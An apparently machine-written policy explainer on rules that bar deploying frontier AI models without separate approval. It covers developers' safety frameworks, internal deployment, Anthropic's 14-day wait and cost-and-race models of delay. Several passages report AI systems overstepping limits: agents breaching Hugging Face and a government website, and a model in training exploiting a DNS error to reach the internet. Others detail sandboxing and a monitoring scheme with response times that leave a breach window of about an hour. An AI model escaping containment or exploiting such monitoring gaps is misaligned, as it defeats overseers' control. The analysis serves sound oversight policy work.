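# Standing default limits on deploying frontier AI models without separate authorisation

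## What a standing default limit is

A standing default limit is a rule that forbids an action at all times unless someone separately approves the specific case. For example, in most countries a company may not sell a new drug until a public agency has judged the evidence for it. In AI, such a limit forbids a team from releasing any model in a certain class until someone outside the team approves the release. AI developers have written similar rules for their own most capable models, and legislators have begun to consider similar laws. Delay is expensive in this industry, and the people who would have to wait often have a say in the rule, so it is an open question whether anyone can keep to such a limit.

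### Frontier models and the forms of deployment

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Piper Alderman, the Australian government announced plans in November 2026 to legislate for such systems, which it describes more loosely as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. Under either description, a model can stop counting as frontier when newer models overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before. A rule that covers "frontier models" without defining them more precisely therefore stops covering old models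 as new ones appear.

Deploying a model means making it available for use, which a developer can do in four ways. It can let its own staff use the model, for instance to write software or to help train the next one. It can give access to selected outsiders, such as testers or a few large customers. It can open the model to the public through an app or a paid interface, while keeping the model itself on its own servers. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter a copy. The developer can later withdraw access in the first three cases, but it cannot recall published weights.

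### The six parts of a limit

The trigger is the test for whether a model falls under the limit. The forbidden action is what the developer may not do with a model under the limit, such as releasing it to the public or using it at all. The authoriser is the person or body that can approve a case, and the standard of evidence is how much the developer must show before the authoriser may approve it. An exception is a case approved in this way while the limit stays in force for every other model; some fields call it a waiver or an exemption. The expiry or review date sets how long the rule, or an approval under it, lasts before someone must review it.

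*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces part of an earlier policy of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if its abilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They had to inform the board and a separate trust before going ahead, but did not need their approval. The rule therefore had a trigger, a forbidden action, a standard of evidence and an authoriser, though the chief executive was also responsible for the company's revenue.

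Many rules resemble a standing default limit but lack part of one. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a report on a model before they deploy it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Nobody has to approve the report, so the law creates a duty to disclose rather than a limit on deployment. According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the voluntary agreements that US companies entered into in 2026 are even vaguer, because it is unclear which agency judges whether a company has complied and no threshold defines a breach. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries mostly about what officials might do with that vagueness, but the vagueness also means that nobody is clearly responsible for refusing a release.

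### Capability thresholds and safety cases

For frontier models, the usual trigger is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, OpenAI placed its model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at that level as one that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

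Regulators have often set thresholds by computing power rather than capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. A regulator can estimate computing power before the model exists, whereas capability shows up only in tests. Even then, a model that fails a test may still succeed for a user with better tools or more patience.

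An authoriser may receive evidence as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. In their sketch of a case for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results and a report from outside experts who attacked the system. The scope includes a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

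No set of tests can directly measure a one-in-ten-million chance, so a safety case must rely heavily on argument, and methods for building such arguments are new. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted templates, including one for the claim that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as unsettled whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. Buhl and colleagues concede that even older industries have little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

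### Bans, moratoriums and the opposite default

A standing default limit differs from a permanent ban in that an authoriser can approve a model if the evidence is good enough. Critics say that such a limit on AI would still amount to a ban. The forum post *Shifting the burden of proof* urged that developers should have to show their models are safe. A reply, *Can you say more about what part of this relates*, objected that nobody knows what such a proof would look like, so enforcing the rule as written would end AI development. The objection is right about proof in the strict sense, but a safety case only has to show that the risk is acceptable in a stated use, and an authoriser can find that a developer has met that standard. How far a limit differs from a ban therefore depends on how demanding the standard of evidence is and whether anyone has the methods to meet it.

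A moratorium with an end date forbids every case until the date and then lapses, whether or not anyone has learned anything in the meantime. A standing limit stays until someone acts to lift it. (A limit that expires unless somebody renews it is halfway to a moratorium.)

Under the opposite default, a developer may release a model unless someone stops it. Anthropic proposed a rule of this sort in a letter to the governor of California in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, the proposal would let the government ask a court to block a model after a review had found a serious risk. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would send their findings to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general concluded that there was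 an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, they could ask a judge to suspend the model's use or further development. A draft that Anthropic gave to federal lawmakers reportedly sets the threshold at a risk of killing or badly injuring 50 people, or of doing $1 billion in damage.

### Who has to prove what on release day

The two defaults differ in who bears the burden of proof, that is, who loses if nobody can settle the question. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that in high-risk industries with mature safety practice, the developer or manufacturer bears that burden.

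Suppose a developer plans to release a model, and the threshold concerns its ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. The day before the release, testers have run two thirds of their tasks. The model failed most of them, succeeded at a few that nobody expected it to, and might do better with tools the testers have not tried. Nobody has shown whether it is dangerous or safe enough to release.

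Under a standing default limit, a developer may not deploy a frontier model until an authoriser approves its safety case. If the evidence does not support the safety case's central claim, the authoriser can withhold approval without finding that the model is dangerous or obtaining a court order. The developer, which bears the expense of the delay, can then finish the tests, add safeguards or train the model further before applying again. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists roughly these options for a regulator in charge of release.

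Under the opposite default, the model is released on the first unless somebody acts to stop it. The testers report their doubts to the responsible official. To block the release, she would have to persuade a judge that the risk is serious, and the same unfinished tests do not give her enough evidence. The release goes ahead, and the testers finish their work while the public uses the model. If the remaining tasks reveal a dangerous ability, the official can then go to court, and the developer can shut off access unless it has published the weights.

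With better evidence the two rules agree.

| Evidence on release day | Standing default limit | Release unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the model is safe enough | Release | Release |
| Shows the model is dangerous | No release | No release |
| Inconclusive | No release | Release |
| Clear, but the reviewer has not finished | No release, even of a safe model | Release, even of a dangerous model |

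The default decides the outcome only when evidence or time runs short. How often that happens depends on how sure the decision-maker has to be. Suppose an authoriser must be 95% confident that a model is safe enough before allowing deployment, while under the opposite rule a judge must be 95% confident that it is not before blocking deployment. Whenever confidence in the model's safety is between 5% and 95%, the default decides. If both needed only a balance of probabilities, the default would matter only in an exact tie. Justice O'Connor, writing for the US Supreme Court in *Greenwich Collieries*, described a rule for such ties, under which the Department of Labor awarded benefits to claimants, among them miners with black lung disease, whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. Frontier models fall between the 5% and 95% thresholds far more often than they produce an exact tie, because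 the tests are immature and the possible harm is large enough that people want to be very sure.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so by OpenAI's own account, the company followed the default limit.

### Use inside the company

A limit on public release leaves the developer free to use the model internally, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this is a large gap. Companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, because researchers find them more useful. They may also give these versions access that no customer gets, such as to private code, other AI systems and the infrastructure that launches training runs. Outsiders see little of this, since no users complain and no journalists test the product. *What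 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, so an unreleased model can still influence the models that are released.

Legal coverage of developers' internal use of AI models is patchy. Researchers at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, reviewed more than 20 legal texts for *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and found that in most of them, "deploy" could be read to include internal use. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers such use. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, lists loss of control among the risks to assess, but Kwon and Casper report that it has no means of enforcement until a developer releases a system externally.

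Events in 2026 suggest that even a rule that starts at "internal use" may start too late. In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and further admissions followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment). In its own scheme, sandboxed work belongs to the research stage, before staff get the model for practical tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute says more generally in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself.

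### Erosion and revision

Limits change, and often they should. A change is a revision if it is based on new evidence about the risk or the safeguards, and erosion if it weakens the limit without new evidence that the forbidden action is safer than people had thought.

A company that raises its cyber threshold after outside experts have spent months attacking its safeguards and failed is revising its limit. If it raises the threshold the week after a rival releases a similar model, the change looks like erosion, because a rival's launch is information about the market. The company may answer that its own release adds little danger once a comparable model is out. That is a claim about risk and may be true, but someone then has to show that the rival's model has the same abilities and that its safeguards are no stronger.

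Twenty releases without a disaster do little to distinguish a 1% risk per release from no risk, because at 1% such a run would still happen about 82% of the time. But the run does make people feel safer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026, would let limits change as confidence grows. Such a change revises a limit if the confidence comes from tests, but erodes it if people have only become used to releases without disasters.

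A standing default limit can weaken in four ways. A developer can decide that a model falls below the threshold, perhaps because the tests were too easy, so the limit never applies. Exceptions can become so common that everyone expects approval and a refusal has to be justified. The authoriser can come to depend on the people who want the release, or remain independent but have too little time to review the evidence. Finally, whoever wrote the limit can raise the threshold or remove a duty. An outsider can detect this last change by comparing two versions of the policy, but detecting the others requires the test reports, the record of approvals, and the dates on which the authoriser received the evidence.

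## The limits AI developers set themselves today

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a document on when they may release a dangerous model. Each company wrote its own document and can change it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is the fifth version of that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the oldest of the three, dates from April 2025.

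| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | "High" or "Critical" capability | "Tracked" or "Critical" Capability Level |
| Forbidden by default | Nothing outright, unless Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Deployment at High; at Critical, also development without safeguards | External deployment; at the research and misalignment levels, also high-risk internal use |
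| Authoriser | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of a safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Evidence | A risk report every three to six months | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An assessment of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at a Critical level |
| If a competitor moves first | The duty to delay ends with the lead | OpenAI may relax its requirements if overall risk does not rise | Rival models count in judging the added risk |

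OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a document for their legal duties, separate from their voluntary framework. OpenAI (2026) published its legal document in May to cover California's law and the EU's code of practice, and called its voluntary Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two documents can define catastrophic risk differently, and only the legal one depends on thresholds of computing power. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the legal document contains every limit in the voluntary one.

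### What the rules forbid

Some of the triggers are hard to apply. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The second test requires Anthropic to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. In both cases, the company that wants to use the model decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

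Suppose a new model could seriously help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. OpenAI would presumably rate it High, and could not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimized" the risk. Google DeepMind could not release it externally until its governance function had accepted the remaining risk based on a safety case. Google's staff could use the model in the meantime, because for misuse risks its framework requires this approval only before external deployment.

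Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against such misuse, which include filters that screen requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the weights. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it must also publish an analysis of the risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but no clause requires a particular finding about the risk before release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy did commit it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

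If Anthropic determines that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This duty can arise after the model is already in use, and Anthropic may use the model during those 30 days.

### Approval and evidence

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and normally only have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind does not name the members of its governance function, so outsiders cannot tell whether those people are also responsible for launching the product.

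The standards of evidence are broad. OpenAI requires risk to be "sufficiently minimized", Google DeepMind requires it to be "acceptable", and Anthropic recommends "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. None of them gives a number like the one-in-ten-million chance in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that it balances safety against innovation. Two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same test results while both following the same standard.

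Outside review could reduce that leeway. Anthropic must commission one when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve their selection. They receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments might embarrass the company, but the reviewers cannot block a release. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

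Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that better reviewers would solve the problem. They argue, as reported by Common Dreams (2026), that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose, so companies would carry on as before with official approval. They were writing about government regulation, but a company's own reviewers rely on the same tests. Their argument applies fully where reviewers treat a failure to find danger as evidence of safety, but less where inconclusive tests block a release.

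### When a competitor moves first

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it may do so only if the overall risk does not rise. How strict this condition is depends on the baseline. If OpenAI measures risk against the level before the rival's release, the rival has already raised it, and OpenAI can hardly relax anything. If it uses the level after that release, its own model may add very little risk, and the condition is easy to meet.

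Google DeepMind counts competitors' models among the ordinary factors in its assessment, instead of having a separate clause for them. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if that protection matches what other developers give to similar models.

This reasoning can be correct for each release and still lower standards across the industry. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards, and a second company does the same because attackers can use the first model anyway. If the first company then fixes its safeguards, attackers can switch to the second model, which has weak safeguards only because the first model once did.

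Under Anthropic's strictest rule, the company must delay development and deployment if it develops a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. The delay lasts until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that US developers are usually only a few months apart, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. Anthropic may therefore never have the evidence needed to trigger the rule.

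Anthropic defends this arrangement as an answer to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not yet happened. It also makes the argument harder to use than Google DeepMind does. If the danger from rival models is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the risk report. The report must then compare competitors' models and safeguards with Anthropic's own, and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

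### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI also have frontier safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares them with those of ten other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements it tracks include conditions for halting development when dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and plans for internal and external oversight. METR describes several of these elements as intentions and stresses that each policy is different. A company's inclusion therefore does not show that it needs approval before a release, or who would give that approval.

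The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a duty to report on risk would constrain Meta or xAI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he admits that he does not know how to specify a risk report that either company would find difficult to game, and adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. This worry applies most to rules that require only a report, because if a release also needs approval, a reviewer can at least refuse an evasive report.

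### OpenAI's reviews between stages

On 18 November OpenAI described three stages for a model: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so the default limit also applies inside the company. Employees may use a model that has passed only the first review, but OpenAI may not offer it to customers.

In the research stage, OpenAI runs models in sandboxes on virtual machines, which isolate the models from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees start using a model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on live monitoring and on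 alignment, meaning that the model tries to do what its developers intend.

OpenAI is clearer about the need for a review than about who conducts it. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so as written, a model could advance without either body looking at the case.

A review between stages also cannot stop harm during a stage. On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in the network's DNS settings, which control how computers look up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The model had not yet reached the review that comes before internal use, so making that review stricter would not have prevented the incident.

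OpenAI has a much faster rule for such cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that inspect a model's activity and alert staff to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a small default limit, because staff are expected to stop the activity when in doubt. A breach could last about an hour even if everyone meets the targets: 30 minutes to issue the alert, 30 minutes to judge it, and 35 seconds for a control system to cut off the model's output. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

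The Preparedness Framework does not yet reflect these practices. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On 5 November, it released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. It still used the existing levels and rated the model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Until OpenAI publishes the new version, outsiders have to work out its current rules from the old framework and a series of announcements.

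### Anthropic's 14-day wait

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) described several restraints that Anthropic had adopted beyond its written policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he presented them as first steps towards voluntarily following the rules he would like to see in law. The most precise is that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

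Suppose Anthropic finishes training such a model on 1 March. An engineer who wants AI to write training code for the next model has to use an older model. Meanwhile, a colleague in security can use the new model to search the company's systems for flaws. On 15 March, the engineer switches to the new model without asking anyone.

Because of that last step, the wait is a short moratorium that restarts with each new model, rather than a standing default limit. Anthropic can hold a model for longer if test results alarm it, but the rule does not require it to.

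The rule also depends on two judgements, and neither Parekh nor Diario TI reports that anyone is responsible for making them. The first is whether a model "advances the frontier". A series of small upgrades might never qualify, even if together they amount to a large advance. The second is whether a project is safety research or capabilities research, and the two overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. A team that is short of time has a reason to describe work on such a method as safety research.

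The 14-day wait probably slows development very little, because researchers can keep using the older model. Suppose the older model lets them work 1.8 times as fast as they could without AI, and the new one would let them work twice as fast. In 14 days with the older model, they do 25.2 days' worth of unaided work instead of the 28 they would have done with the new one. They then make up the difference in 1.4 days using the new model. Even if the new model tripled their unaided speed, the wait would delay them by less than six days.

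The larger benefit is that testers have two weeks with the model before it can affect its successor. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Two weeks may be enough to catch obvious faults, but it is a short time to find out whether a model would quietly sabotage research. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for a legal rule. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers even those periods too short and thinks nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

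### The training delay and the hold on releases

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first large phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story, quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He says the delay helped the company move people to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work, and more than 100 are to follow. Anthropic will extend the delay if Amodei is not satisfied with the progress by January, but it has not said what would satisfy him.

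The same Reuters story confirms that Anthropic has "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and delayed the full internal deployment of one. According to Parekh, the pause on releases will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The pause is therefore a default limit with a condition for lifting it, but there is no published figure for how well the classifiers must perform. The word "general" seems to leave Anthropic free to give selected customers access.

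Parekh and Diario TI both report that Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. In his essay, he says he hopes to formalise them over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can end them without following the procedure for changing its written policy. Under that procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. The July version of the policy predates the measures. Unless a later version adopts them, Amodei could give researchers the new model on day nine of a wait without breaching the policy, and an employee could complain but could not report a policy violation.

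An experiment should also produce a result, but Anthropic has not announced what it will measure. If it later shortens the wait, it could say that testers consistently found every serious problem in the first three days, when the real reason was that a rival had overtaken it. Unless Anthropic chooses a measure in advance, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it changed the wait because of evidence or competitive pressure. However, no developer has enough experience with such waits to know the right length, so a permanent promise of 14 days might be a mistake. Anthropic could keep the flexibility to change the length and still commit to publishing its reasons before doing so.

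### Which rules are default limits

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have true default prohibitions. OpenAI may not deploy a High model before it has sufficiently reduced the risk, or move a model to the next stage without a safety review. Google DeepMind may not release a model past one of its capability levels until the governance function has accepted the remaining risk. Under these rules, a release should not go ahead on inconclusive evidence, although the broad standards give the approver a lot of discretion. Anthropic's hold on general releases is also a default prohibition while it lasts. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead would also be a prohibition, but it may never apply.

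Most of Anthropic's written policy requires the company to assess risk. It must publish reports, explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and admit when it considers the absolute risk significant. It can do all of this and still release the model. Google DeepMind must likewise assess risk by testing a new frontier model before its first external deployment, but the result can trigger a prohibition.

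The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap, which the company describes as "not hard commitments", are statements of intent. So are its recommendations to the industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. The 14-day wait is harder to classify. It forbids a specific use of a specific model, and staff can check the date more easily than they can judge whether a risk is "acceptable". But it lapses without anyone's approval, and Anthropic has not committed to applying it to the next model, so it remains a statement of intent until the company writes it into its policy.

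## What waiting costs the developer and the public

A developer loses money while it holds a model back, and the public goes without a better model. Both benefit if someone finds a danger in that time. But the developer bears only part of the harm from a dangerous release and can lose customers to rivals while it waits, so a delay that benefits the public can still hurt the developer.

### A small model of a delay

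Suppose a developer has finished an AI system and can either release it now or spend *w* more weeks testing it. There is a chance *p* that the system is dangerous and, if it is, a chance *q* that the tests reveal it. A dangerous system would do harm worth *L* after release. If the tests reveal the danger, the developer fixes it and the harm never happens, so waiting prevents expected harm of *pqL*. Each week of waiting also costs the public *b*, the benefit people would have had from using the system. In total, the public gains:

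*pqL* − *wb*

The developer would pay for only a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. It gives up revenue *r* for each week it waits, and it loses *m*, the value of the business that customers take to rivals in the meantime. The developer therefore gains:

*pqsL* − *wr* − *m*

In an example with invented numbers, a system has a 2% chance of being dangerous, tests have a 50% chance of revealing the danger, and the harm would be $100bn. Waiting for the tests prevents expected harm of 0.02 × 0.5 × $100bn, or $1bn. A six-week wait at $0.1bn a week costs the public $0.6bn, so the public is $0.4bn better off in expectation.

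The developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, so testing saves it $0.1bn. Waiting costs it $0.05bn a week, or $0.3bn over six weeks, and another $0.5bn in business lost to rivals. After counting the $0.1bn saved, the developer is $0.7bn worse off if it waits.

Two changes would make waiting cheaper for the developer. If all its rivals waited too, it would lose no business to them, and *m* would be zero. If the law made it pay for half the harm instead of a tenth, *s* would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. The table shows the developer's gain or loss in each case. The public gains $0.4bn in every case.

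| | Rivals release | Rivals wait |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for 10% of the harm | −$0.7bn | −$0.2bn |
| Developer pays for 50% of the harm | −$0.3bn | +$0.2bn |

The developer gains from waiting only if both things change. It then gains exactly half as much as the public, because it gets half as much benefit from each week of use and pays for half the harm. Making it pay for all the harm would go too far, because if its rivals also waited, it would gain from any wait of up to 20 weeks, although the public starts to lose after ten.

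The developer also has reason to stop testing sooner than the public would want. Each percentage point added to the chance of finding the danger is worth $0.02bn to the public, so another week of testing is worthwhile if it adds at least five points. For a developer that pays for a tenth of the harm, each point is worth only $0.002bn, so another week would have to add at least 25 points, even without a rival.

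### What the calculation leaves out

Customers keep paying for the old system during a wait, so *r* is only the extra revenue that the new one would bring. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $1.3bn a week. The $0.05bn in the example would be 4% of that. If a new model raised revenue by 15% instead, *r* would be about $0.2bn, and a company of that size would lose $0.7bn by waiting even with both changes in place. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much extra for a system that was worth less to them, so the public benefit would probably be at least $0.2bn a week. At $0.2bn a week, six weeks of waiting would cost the public $1.2bn and prevent only $1bn of harm, so the public should not want the wait either.

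The answer is just as sensitive to the danger. If *p* is 1% instead of 2%, the public loses $0.1bn by waiting. Nobody can measure such a probability to within a percentage point, and the developer usually makes the estimate. The harm could also be much larger than $100bn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If *L* is $300bn, the public gains $2.4bn by waiting, but the developer in the original example still loses $0.5bn.

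Liability also stops working for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. Anthropic also admits in the filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate them, in which case *q* would be low however long the planned wait.

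Some of the harm also falls on competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any developer could bring "public backlash" and sweeping regulation for all of them. Each company therefore benefits when the others are careful but bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

### Why a promise to wait is hard to keep

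Suppose a developer promises in January to wait six weeks whenever tests are inconclusive. The promise attracts researchers who care about safety and customers who worry about risk, and together they are worth $1bn to the company. The developer expects a wait to cost $0.7bn, so it makes the promise sincerely.

In November a model's tests come back inconclusive. By then the researchers have joined and the customers have signed their contracts. Breaking the promise saves the company $0.7bn, and it estimates that the loss of trust will cost it $0.4bn, so it releases the model.

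The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, known as time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan can be the best option when it is made but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not build flood defences there. Once the houses exist, however, it makes sense to protect them, and people who foresee this build there anyway.

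If researchers and customers can foresee November's decision, they will ignore the promise in January, and the company will never get its $1bn. It would do better if it could bind itself to the promise. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are hard to change quickly, and suggested that Congress could pass rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years. A developer could similarly apply a looser limit only to models whose training had not yet started.

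A developer can also avoid the temptation by promising less. According to Tech Trenches' critical commentary *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic said in a June 2026 report that it would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Under that condition *m* is zero. But a single rival's refusal would release Anthropic from the promise. And in the example above, a developer that pays for a tenth of the harm loses money by waiting even when all its rivals wait.

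### How a race changes the choice

The calculation so far holds *m* fixed, but *m* depends on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this interaction among several teams racing to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster for everyone. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing. When enmity is zero, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and when enmity is one, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

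Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. It would prefer an almost 80% chance of winning safely to a certain safe win by the leader, which it values half as much as its own. The leader therefore has to cut safety until the follower no longer gains by overtaking it. That happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, here 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%.

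The leader takes this risk even though it knows exactly how large the risk is. Better information about the danger would not help it, and better information about its rivals can make matters worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and that adding more teams can increase it too. Public rankings of AI models provide this kind of information every week. (Information about a rival's safety measures is different, because it can reassure a developer that it will not lose out by waiting.)

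The race in this model has one winner and one prize, which exaggerates how much losing a lead hurts a developer. AI companies sell successive versions to customers who can switch back, so a developer that waits may recover some of its position with the next release.

### Evidence of commercial pressure

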